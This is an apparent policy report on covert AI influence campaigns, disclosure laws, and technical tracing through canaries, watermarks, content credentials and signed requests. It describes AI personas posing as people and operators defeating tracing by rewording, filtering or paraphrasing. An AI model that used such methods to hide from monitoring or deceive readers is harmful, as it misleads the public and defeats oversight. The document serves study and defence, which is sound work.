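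When the Journal asked whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation, Parscale answered, "What do you define as a real organization?" Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG* reports that a candidate challenging an Arizona congressman in a primary filed a complaint with the state's attorney general, alleging that the texts were election interference.

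Parscale's main defence is that his firm has hidden nothing. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the reporter for the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, because the firm had disclosed the entities and activities in its filings. He was answering questions about the websites, and he is largely right about those. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* describes the sites using roughly 100 of the firm's filings, and each site names Clock Tower X and Israel in its footer. The defence fails for the texts, because someone who gets one from "Emma" doesn't know there is a filing to look up.

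According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, simulated what AI systems would be most likely to use, and the team then created nine websites to match. Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success but provided no data. In Axios' own test, ChatGPT cited none of the sites.

Drop Site News got different results in July. It asked the AI search service Perplexity whether enhancing military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia, one of Parscale's sites, as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. The two tests used different chatbots, three months apart, so they don't contradict each other. A few queries can't show how many people have received such answers.

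Drop Site News also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli campaign, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The test was easy because the question named the site. Someone asking about military cooperation has no reason to mention Allyvia and, as The Intercept points out, would have to request the chatbot's sources, open the site and scroll to the bottom to find the statement. Clock Tower X complies with the labelling rule on the page, but a chatbot that reuses the text may leave out the label.

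A similar chain produced a more deceptive website for the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which presented itself as an American research body. Porath (2026), in *Israel's flailing chatbot army*, describes a Guardian investigation of the institute. Between August 6 and 14, 2026, its site published 124 "research papers" totaling more than 560,000 words, with no named researchers. Most of the titles were questions someone might type into a chatbot. The site originally claimed to have no external funding.

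The Guardian linked the site to Piro, a New York media company, through Piro's filings with the Justice Department. In them, Piro stated that it distributed the material for Havas Media Germany, which was working for Israel's government advertising agency. The filings were accurate, but the site carried a false statement, and the two were not connected until reporters compared them.

### The Reddit experiment

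From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it, without telling anyone on the forum. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the model that these people had given informed consent.

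The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it, so the accounts were supervised much more closely than MJ Rathbun and were not agents in the full sense. The effect on readers was much the same. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that nobody on the forum had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The invented life stories probably raised that rate, so it doesn't measure the skill of AI writing alone.

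Reddit banned some of the accounts during the study, but the forum's moderators learned who was responsible only because the researchers told them after it ended. The moderators disclosed the study publicly in April 2025 and withheld the researchers' names at their request. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. A marketing firm running the same accounts would not have had a study protocol requiring it to disclose its role.

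### Operations that model vendors traced

In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably from China, that it had found through its customers' accounts. The customers used ChatGPT to write short comments in several languages, which appeared on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. They also wrote replies to their own posts to make it look as if the posts had attracted discussion. In one case, accounts in the network criticised a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, and the customers then had ChatGPT write an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash.

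The same customers used ChatGPT for their office work, including a performance review that described in detail how they had set up and run the operation. OpenAI compared the review with the operation's activity on social media and found a close match. Outsiders could have noticed that the comments resembled one another, but only OpenAI could read the review. It banned the customers' ChatGPT accounts without publicly naming the organisation behind them.

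A vendor has less information about who is behind an agent when its customer works for somebody else. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a customer was selling political influence as a service. The customer used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook and to decide when each one should like, share or comment on a post. If other users accused a persona of being a bot, it was instructed to reply with humour and sarcasm. The personas had interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts.

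Anthropic could see the configuration and at least four separate campaigns, aimed at audiences in different countries. It thought the campaigns looked like the work of states but could not confirm this, because the clients dealt with the customer, not with Anthropic. It banned the customer's accounts and published its findings without naming the customer or any client.

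## Laws and bills on disclosure by AI systems and their operators

People who argued with the personas that OpenAI and Anthropic traced never learned who ran them. Legislators have passed many rules about bots and AI systems since 2018, but under nearly all the rules now in force, those people would have learned only that software wrote the comments.

### Is this a machine?

| Rule | Applies from | Who must disclose | What people learn | Who enforces it |
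|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | July 2019 | Anyone using a bot to deceive Californians over a sale or a vote | That the account is a bot | Public prosecutors |
| Utah AI law, as amended | May 2025 | Businesses using generative AI with consumers, if a consumer asks | That it is AI | State consumer protection division |
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | AI services, platforms and people who post | That AI made the content | Internet regulator and other agencies |
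| Maine chatbot law | September 2025 | Businesses whose chatbot could pass for a person | That it is not a person | Attorney general |
| New York AI companion law | November 2025 | Companies that run AI companions | That it is not a person, repeated every three hours | Attorney general |
| California companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Companies whose companion chatbots could pass for a person | That it is not a person | Users harmed by a violation |
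| California AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | Companies whose image, audio or video generators have over a million monthly users | Which company's system made the file, and when | Attorney general, city and county lawyers |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2026 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | That they are dealing with AI, or that AI made the content | National authorities |

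California's bot law is the oldest of these and narrower than it sounds. It defines a bot as an online account whose posts are all, or almost all, automated. Somebody breaks the law only by doing all of the following:

1. using a bot to communicate with a person in California;
2. intending to mislead that person about its being artificial;
3. doing so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message;
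4. aiming to sell something or influence a vote.

Disclosing the bot is a complete defence, so a campaign can comply with one sentence. The law's narrow wording protects much of the satire and art that Lamo and Calo worried about, but it also makes the law hard to use against an operator. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was not about a sale or a vote. The "Friends for Peace" texts asked for opinions on Israel, and a prosecutor would have to show that they were aimed at an election. Intent is another obstacle because an agent may deny being a machine without being told to.

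The newer chatbot laws in Maine and California apply when a reasonable person would be misled, regardless of intent, and a court can judge this largely from the conversation. But they cover commerce and companionship, so neither applies to a persona that argues about zoning. Utah's law depends on the consumer clearly asking. Beth Surdut told "Friends for Peace" that she didn't think the sender was real, which might not count as asking, and her conversation was not a consumer transaction. A bipartisan Senate bill on chatbot transparency has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *US SB5117* (2026).

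California's AI Transparency Act requires covered companies to embed hidden data in the images, audio and video their systems generate, and to offer a free tool that reads it. The data identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, but not the customer. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the provenance data they find in posts. The Act does not cover text, which is most of what agents publish.

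China's labeling measures cover text. AI services must add a visible label and hidden data that identifies the service, platforms must check for that data, and people who post AI content must declare it. A user can ask a service for output without the visible label, but the service must then tell the user about their duty to label it and must keep a log of who received it for at least six months. China also requires internet services to verify their users' identities, so the state can often find an operator whom readers cannot identify. This makes enforcement easier, but it removes the anonymity that *McIntyre* protects in the United States.

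### Article 50

The EU's rules divide responsibility between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one under its own authority. A firm that sells texting agents would be a provider. An operator is usually a deployer but can also be a provider.

Three of the duties in Article 50 matter for agents:

- Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
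- Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

Most of Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, gave generative systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* gives February 2, 2027 as the date for making watermark detection work across systems. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI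 Act update*.

The European Commission supports the rules with a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which it announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), and with its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding but, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the law.

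The guidelines list "AI bots on social networks" among the systems that must identify themselves. They also weaken SparkFire's defence that humans take part in its conversations, because the duty applies even if a human could step in. If a conversation mixes human and AI messages, the AI messages need disclosure unless the humans who sent them had properly reviewed them and were the main participants in the conversation. A campaign whose agent holds thousands of conversations a day could not meet that condition.

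Other passages leave room for an operator to avoid the rules:

- A company that commissions an advertisement, and doesn't control whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. The duty stays with the agency, so the principal can buy AI speech without owing any disclosure under Article 50.
- Platforms and hosts that only distribute content have no duties under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.
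- People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt from deployers' duties, even when they post deepfakes on social media.
- AI systems developed solely for scientific research are exempt. One of the guidelines' examples is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, which is close to what the Zurich researchers did on Reddit.

Operators outside the EU are covered if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output. Posting a deepfake on the open internet can be enough, but these operators are hard to find and fine.

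Because the personal exemption applies only to deployers, hobbyists may still have duties as providers. Suppliers of open-source components are not subject to Article 50, so a person who assembles those components into a working agent could count as its provider. The guidelines don't address that case directly.

### The American labelling bill

On June 24, 2026, Senators Schatz, Curtis and Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), which would bring the United States closer to the European position. It would require visible and machine-readable labels on realistic AI images, audio and video, and large platforms would have to show and preserve them. Anyone who makes a chatbot available to users would have to identify it as one, and the bill's definition of a chatbot includes systems that post publicly. The FTC would enforce these duties.

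The bill defines a chatbot as a type of "generative artificial intelligence system", which it defines as one that creates images, audio or video. A firm whose agent produces only text could therefore argue that the agent is not a chatbot, although the drafters clearly meant to include systems that post text.

Its anti-circumvention terms are stricter than anything in the older disclosure laws. The bill would prohibit:

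- knowingly adding false information about where AI content came from, in order to deceive;
- knowingly distributing AI content without its label, or human content with a false AI label, for financial benefit;
- selling tools designed mainly to remove or fake the labels.

The Justice Department, the states, and any AI company or platform harmed by a violation could sue for up to $2,500 for each act or $25,000 for each violation. This would give companies a reason to pursue the sellers of label-removing software, whom a regulator might never notice. The bill would do little about an agent that writes comments, because it mostly covers images, audio and video. The labels would also not identify the operator. The machine-readable data must identify the system, its version and the time, but need not include personal information about the user.

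Supporters argue that people should know whether what they see is real. The Authors Guild endorsed the bill because it believes readers deserve to know whether a human wrote what they read, according to *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. But the bill leaves labels on text to a working group that would only make recommendations. A 2023 version did not become law, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*. The experiments on labels are another reason for doubt, since a plain AI notice did not change how persuasive written messages or a chatbot were.

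### Who paid?

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 10, 2025, requires more than the American disclaimer rules. Each political advertisement must carry a label naming its sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. It must also identify the election concerned, state whether the advertiser targeted the audience, and link to a notice with details of the money involved. In the Lakeside example, an advertisement by Hillside would have to name whoever controlled Hillside. It would not have to name the developer if the developer only gave money and had no control. National authorities enforce the regulation and can impose fines of up to 6% of annual turnover.

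The regulation defines political advertising to include messages that a group produces in-house as well as those it pays to place, so a party that ran its own personas could fall under it without buying ad space. The regulation excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and an operator would naturally claim that each persona was expressing a personal opinion.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Google cited the broad definition of political advertising, and Meta cited the burden and uncertainty of the rules. Their withdrawal reduces transparency, because campaigns that can't buy advertisements have more reason to rely on ordinary posts, influencers and free accounts, where platforms don't ask who is paying. The extent of this shift is uncertain, but a strict rule on paid messages will push some campaigning towards unpaid ones.

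In July 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a rule requiring broadcasters to ask buyers of political advertisements whether the ads contained AI-generated content and, if so, to disclose it on air and in the station's public file. The proposal built on existing sponsor identification rules, which disclose who paid for an ad, and added disclosure of AI use. The commission voted three to two to issue it. Supporters wanted audiences to know when a voice or picture was artificial. Commissioner Carr dissented, arguing that a rule covering broadcasters but not the internet would confuse the public, and the chairman of the Federal Election Commission thought the FCC was intruding on his agency's authority. Carr became FCC chairman in January 2025, and the proposal never became a rule.

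Phone calls are the main exception to the American pattern. Federal rules require callers who use an artificial or prerecorded voice to state at the start who is responsible for the call. In February 2024, after a robocall imitated President Biden's voice to voters in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. An AI agent that phones voters must therefore identify who is responsible for the call. The disclosure requirement would not apply if the agent sent the same words by text, because a text message doesn't use a voice.

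The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Magaziner, comes closest to treating a configuration as something a sponsor can buy. Its August 2026 text would require anyone who operates a conversational AI tool with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a third party had supplied or paid for the tool's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) under a commercial arrangement. The disclosure would have to remain when a user saved, exported or shared the conversation, which addresses the problem of screenshots. Operators could not let the tool deny being AI, or deny a commercial relationship, to somebody who asked directly, and they would have to keep an up-to-date internal record of every such arrangement.

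Suppose a developer paid a texting firm to run an agent that argued for rezoning, and the agent reached 60,000 people a month. If the bill applied, each conversation would have to disclose the type of relationship, such as "sponsored", but not the developer's name. People harmed could sue for up to $1,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if greater, but they would first need to suspect that somebody had paid. The internal record would then help, because a court or the FTC could demand it. The bill would not cover a group that writes and pays for its own agent's instructions, because the group has no third party to disclose.

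### Who directed it?

The European Commission's guidelines are the most direct about whom an agent should name. They state that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", because people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is responsible for its actions. Under the guidelines, a provider that can't tell in advance when its agent will interact with a human should design and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely.

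A duty to name the person on whose behalf an agent acts would solve much of the problem if it held, but its legal basis is thin. Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The naming duty appears in guidelines, which state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority. The duty also falls on the provider, which builds the agent but may not know who will use it. A provider can add a field for the operator's name, but it can't easily stop the operator from entering "Friends for Peace". And "on whose behalf" could mean the operator, its client, or whoever funds the client.

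Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act concerns agents that shop, post and manage accounts for people. Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. The draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would work as follows:

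1. Platforms with more than 50 million American users would have to open an interface through which users' chosen agents could act for them, including by posting.
2. Whoever offers or operates such an agent would first register with the FTC, which could accept self-attestation. People who run an agent only for themselves would count too.
3. The agent would keep records of its actions and give them to its user on request.
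4. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, would identify or write standards for proving that a user had authorised an agent.
5. The FTC could remove providers that broke the rules, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered ones.

The June draft of Sen. Mark Warner's bill on AI agents does not expressly require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the bill would. The draft calls for ways to verify an agent's identity, its registration and its user's permission, which might amount to such a link once the FTC and the standards agency write the details. A summary from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, describes agents showing websites that they are authorised. In either version, the platform would learn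 that someone had authorised the agent, but people reading the agent's posts would not.

Warner's office presents the bill as a way to let small agent companies compete with the largest platforms and to make agents loyal to their users. Critics mostly doubt that it can work yet. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) argues that the bill's duties depend on reliable records of agents' goals and reasoning, which nobody can yet produce. Goodman also thinks a registry depends on the FTC being more independent than it has been since the Supreme Court let presidents fire its commissioners. But Goodman notes that the bill avoids the most serious First Amendment problems by concentrating on commerce.

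The bill's larger weakness in dealing with hidden speakers is that it requires registration only for agents that use the new interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control an ordinary browser and act on a platform as if they were the user. An operator running 300 personas this way would have no reason to switch to the interface and register.

### Bots that hide from websites

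The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 and still in committee in September, would put pressure on that method. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a stealth bot as software, including an AI agent, that visits a website without first disclosing its identity and purpose. Nobody could:

- "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" a stealth bot in a way likely to damage or burden a site's technical or commercial operation;
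- intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service.

The FTC could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could sue as well. The words "direct" and "cause" cover a principal that hires somebody else to run the bot, whom Article 50 often does not cover. Read literally, the ban on disguise would also cover an operator whose agent signs up to a social network as a human named Emma. The sponsors wrote it with scraping in mind, so a court might read it more narrowly.

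Under the bill, a bot discloses information to the website, mainly an accurate user-agent string (a line of text that software sends to identify itself when it requests a page) and a description of what the bot will do with the content. The bill does not require the website to pass this information on to readers, or the bot to name the person giving it instructions.

New York's legislature passed a similar measure in June, limited to bots that visit news sites. The State Senate bill requires the string to name the company behind the software, which for many agents would be a vendor rather than the operator. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, point out that the bill would give news organisations an unusual power to subpoena internet providers to identify suspected violators without first filing a lawsuit. The bill does not seem to limit how news organisations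 use the names. In mid-October it was still awaiting the governor's signature.

News publishers are the main supporters of the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. Their trade body, the News/Media Alliance, argues that bot traffic is "hurting our ability to serve our readers". The announcement from Rep. Laurel Lee's office, *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, lists The New York Times, News Corp and Reddit among the backers. Publishers have a practical case, because they need to tell search engines from data resellers to decide which to admit to their sites.

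*What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) lists reasons for a bot to stay unidentified. A researcher checking whether a shop charges different people different prices needs the shop to treat each visit as a customer's. Journalists investigate sites without tipping off their subjects, security researchers look for weaknesses, lawyers gather evidence, and archives save pages before they disappear. Brown cites Re:Create, a coalition, which argues that requiring bots to identify themselves would interfere with reporting on algorithmic pricing and discrimination.

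The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act partly answers this objection, because it punishes a bot for failing to identify itself only when harm to the site is likely. A few hundred price checks would rarely burden a large shop. But the ban on posing as a human has no such condition, so it would apply to a journalist who used an AI agent to check prices. The AI Labeling Act lets good-faith researchers remove or fake labels to test them, while the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act has no exemption for research or journalism. Adding one would protect most of Brown's examples. The exemption could still exclude personas that deceive the public, since they hide their identity from the people they are trying to persuade, rather than from a company under investigation.

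## Tests of technical tracing and marking

A regulator must find a hidden operator before enforcing a disclosure duty against them. The observability gap makes this difficult, because the recipient has the agent's messages while the model vendor has the account behind them. Engineers have proposed two ways around this gap. An investigator can trace an agent through the vendor's logs after a complaint, or companies can mark agents' outputs and requests so that others can check where they came from.

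### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues propose bridging the observability gap with canaries, distinctive signals placed in text that an agent will read. An agent's software normally passes whatever the agent reads to the model, so the signal ends up in the vendor's log next to a customer account. Victims don't contact the vendor themselves. They report to an "authority", such as a police force, that the vendor has vetted in advance. The protocol then has five steps:

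1. The authority chooses the signals. If the operator doesn't seem to be evading detection, one random string is enough. Otherwise it picks several signals that look like a normal part of the conversation.
2. It places them where the agent will read them and notes the time. With a texting agent, it can simply reply. If an agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant the signals there, with a trigger that fires when something reads them.
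3. It sends the signals and the time to the participating vendors, since it may not know which of them hosts the model.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active around that time (a session is a connected series of calls to a model) and flags any that contain enough of the signals.
5. A vendor that finds a match can deal with the customer itself, for example with a warning, or give the account details to the authority for a legal investigation.

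In the "Friends for Peace" campaign, an investigator could have replied to "Emma" and mentioned an invented project with a code in its name. If the texts came from a hosted model, the vendor could have found the account that received the code. That account would probably have belonged to SparkFire, so the investigator would still have needed the payment records to link it to Israel's foreign ministry.

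If a passage the agent has already received is long enough to be unique within the time window, it can serve as the signal, and the authority doesn't need to plant one. A recipient's own text message might therefore be enough, as long as the vendor still has the log.

### Exact strings and meanings

Chocron and colleagues test two kinds of signal. A *lexical* canary is an exact string, such as a random code or a case number that fits the conversation, and the vendor finds it with a text search. A *semantic* canary is a feature of meaning or style, such as a habit of asking rhetorical questions, and the vendor needs a trained classifier to spot it.

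The tests covered exact strings and semantic canaries in chats and forum threads written by a language model, across 21 harmless scenarios and 21 malicious ones, including fake personas posting on forums. When the operator did not try to hide, the vendor found nearly every exact string, with almost no false matches. When a second model reworded the incoming text first, only about a fifth of the strings survived, although an appendix gives a figure nearer 60%. Semantic canaries survived much better, and in chats with 20 of them, the vendor still found more than 97% of the sessions after rewording.

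Visible strings on web pages usually reached the model because the agent had to read them. Strings hidden in a page's code were often lost, even when nobody was trying to evade tracing, because many agents simplify a page before passing it to the model.

An operator who knows about the protocol can filter what the agent reads, but can't tell which signals were planted. Suppose there are 50 possible signals, the authority plants 25 at random, and the vendor requires 18 matches. If the operator removes eight signals, the agent goes undetected only if all eight were planted, which has a probability of about 0.2%. (Chocron and colleagues use an approximation that gives 0.38%.) The operator can improve these odds by removing more signals, but then the agent loses information it needs.

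The clearest test of how much filtering reduces an agent's performance used hacking exercises. The agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts without a filter, but in only 4 with a filter instructed to look for canaries. This result probably overstates the loss for agents that argue or persuade, because a hacking agent needs exact file names, while a texting agent can answer a voter from the gist of a message.

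A larger chat test, with 180,000 marked conversations and as many unmarked ones, supports that doubt. Simple rewording did little to hide the sessions from the vendor. Detection fell further when the operator knew the published list of signal types and rewrote the messages to disguise them. When the authority planted nine signals, the vendor found 92% of these disguised sessions if it required two matches, but only 47% if it required four.

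### How many innocent sessions match

The expected number of false matches is the number of unrelated sessions in the time window multiplied by the chance that one of them contains enough signals. The largest search in the paper's speed tests covered 13,000 sessions, which gives these results:

| Setting | Signals planted | Matches required | Unrelated sessions flagged | False matches in 13,000 sessions | Correct session found, without evasion |
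|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | About 1% | About 130 | Nearly always |
| Forum threads | 20 | 13 | About 1% | About 130 | About 73% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | None in about 7,000 | Probably fewer than 6 | Nearly always |
| Hacking exercises | 7 | 5 | 3.8% | About 490 | Always |

Chocron and colleagues describe narrowing a search over millions of concurrent sessions to a short list. At a 1% false-positive rate, a million sessions would produce 10,000 false matches. A random string avoids this problem because it will almost never appear in an unrelated session by chance, but rewording destroys this kind of signal.

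The vendor can reduce false matches by requiring more signals to match. In the larger chat test, each signal had a 0.5% chance of being falsely detected in an unrelated conversation. If the signals occur independently, the chance of detecting at least two of the nine is about 0.09%, or roughly 880 false matches in a million sessions. The chance of detecting at least four is about 8 in 100 million, so a million sessions would usually produce no false matches. But requiring four cut the vendor's success rate against the informed operator to 47%.

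Signals don't occur independently. In the hacking exercises, the researchers set each signal's false alarm rate at about 20%. If the signals were independent, about 0.5% of unrelated sessions would have matched on five of the seven, but the measured rate was eight times higher. Features of style and subject tend to occur together, so a vendor should rely on measured rates rather than multiply the rates for individual signals.

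Chocron and colleagues don't test one check that is possible for speech. The authority has the agent's reply and the vendor logs its models' output, so staff could search the 130 flagged sessions for the one that produced the reply, unless the operator also reworded the output. This check would matter most on public forums, where several agents may read the comment containing the canary. All their sessions would match, although only one agent is under investigation.

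### Content credentials

Companies can also attach evidence of origin in advance. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a specification for this, which defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content (C2PA, 2025). A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a *manifest*, a list of claims about the file's origin and edits, and signs it with a private key. A certificate links the key to its holder. If anyone changes the signed claims, the signature no longer matches.

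A valid signature on a content credential shows that the claims in it are the ones the key holder signed. It can't reveal events that nobody recorded, or show that a photographed scene was real, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. The signature usually identifies the maker of the camera or software. Credentials can also include a statement about a person's identity, but its reliability depends on which outside identity system the creator chose. An image posted by a campaign's agent might carry proof of which company's generator made it but no information about the campaign.

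The credentials often don't reach the reader. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove them, so although a manifest is evidence, nothing can be inferred from its absence. C2PA states that its specification does not protect against complete removal. Credentials are also rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that only 15 of 6,845 images collected by its crawler had a manifest by July 2026.

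Credentials that survive can still mislead. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the specification failed to meet its own security goals:

- Checking software doesn't have to find out whether a company has revoked a certificate. After somebody used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one checking tool called the signature valid, another called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
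- An attacker can replace the date on which a file was signed without detection.
- An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, though nobody had changed the file. American broadcasters have to keep records of political advertisements for two years, so a credential could expire before the record does.

Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound and call the idea promising. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on the credentials for journalism or legal evidence yet.

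Guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) describes "durable" credentials, which add a watermark to the image and store a fingerprint of it. If an upload removes the manifest, the watermark or fingerprint can lead back to a stored copy of it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) supports using watermarks for this purpose, but only for information that isn't critical to security. This should make credentials on images more useful, but text typed into a comment box or a messaging service has no media file to carry a manifest.

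### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one widely studied method, the software splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word, based on the previous word, and nudges the model towards green words. Someone who knows how the lists were made can count the green words to test for the watermark.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. An ordinary text of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) would contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a detector requires a count four standard deviations above the average, a 200-token text needs at least 129 green tokens, or about 65%. A 40-token reply, about the length of many comments, needs at least 33, or about 83%. Short posts are therefore hard to identify even when nobody has altered them.

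A detected watermark links the text to a model or to whoever holds the key. *VOW* (2026) claims only that a positive result shows consistency with a particular key, and only for text that is still relatively intact. Chocron and colleagues point out that a watermark can at best show which model wrote something, not which customer was using the model.

Rewording weakens watermark evidence, though tests disagree about how much. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, generated 30 texts with each of three watermarking methods. Before rewording, the detectors missed between 70% and 83% of them. After a language model reworded the texts while keeping their meaning, the detectors found no watermark in 199 of 200 rewrites of texts they had originally caught. This result is limited because the 200 rewrites came from only 20 texts, and one of the methods was an open-source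 version of Google's SynthID-Text, not Google's own system.

Other results are less extreme:

- *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a new watermark on two models and still detected 34.9% and 57.0% of the texts after paraphrasing.
- A larger study that Tamim and Khan cite found that detection of SynthID fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing.
- In *Vaporizer* (2026), the most effective attack on SynthID succeeded on only 14% of samples.

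The researchers used different models, paraphrasing tools and cut-offs, which probably explains much of the spread. But American federal courts consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, and these studies don't provide a stable one. The SynthID detector that Tamim and Khan tested falsely flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts after software had paraphrased them, so a person who uses a rewriting tool could come under suspicion.

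Text can carry a model's watermark even if that model didn't write it. People can forge a watermark, and a model trained on another model's output can inherit traces of the other model's watermark. A regulator who treats the mark as proof could therefore blame the wrong vendor.

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding user-identifying information in generated content for controlled tracing. Such a mark would come much closer to identifying the operator, but every post would carry a hidden identifier, including posts by people who have done nothing wrong.

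### Signed requests and agent identities

Websites usually recognise software by its user-agent string, which anybody can copy. It is more reliable for the agent's software to sign its requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol in which the software signs each request with a private key and indicates where the website can find the matching public key to check the signature. The protocol was still a working draft in September 2026.

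The signature shows that the request came from a holder of the key, normally the company that builds or hosts the agent. It doesn't prove that an AI is at work, because an ordinary script can use the same identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes. Copies and screenshots of a post also don't include the signature. But if the platform keeps a record of signatures, an investigator can learn which company to ask and may not need to send canaries to every vendor.

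The method also depends on agents taking part. *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that voluntary schemes don't work for browsing agents that fail to identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues found one developer advertising that its agent browses "like a human". *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes self-identification by agents as still a courtesy that vendors offer, and verifiable identity as the next problem to solve.

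A *delegated* credential comes closest to identifying the person on whose behalf an agent acts. It is a grant of authority that a website can trace back to a person or organisation, like a signed letter authorising somebody to collect a parcel. Otsuka and colleagues find that existing standards handle a single step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard verifies a longer chain. The "Friends for Peace" campaign had such a chain, with three firms between Israel and the texting software. Even a perfect standard would help only if each party agreed to issue the credential, and a principal who wanted to stay hidden would refuse.

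### Shared limits

Canaries don't work on an open-weight model that an operator runs on its own machines, and the operator can also leave out watermarks and signatures. Chocron and colleagues designed their protocol only for hosted models, which they consider the usual commercial arrangement. Operators who avoid hosted models lose access to the most capable ones, but they don't need the most capable model to write a convincing comment.

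Spreading calls across several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, doesn't defeat a canary if the vendor that received the canary takes part in the protocol, but the authority may see only part of the operation. Chocron and colleagues tested individual sessions and leave open how to combine matches from a campaign that uses many agents, accounts and vendors.

A vendor can search only the logs it has kept, and searching for semantic canaries also requires the session text, or data derived from it, to be readily available. Complaints often arrive late, when logs may have expired. Outsiders, for example, took months to connect SparkFire with the "Friends for Peace" texts. The authority can plant a new canary while the agent is still running, but not after the operator has shut it down.

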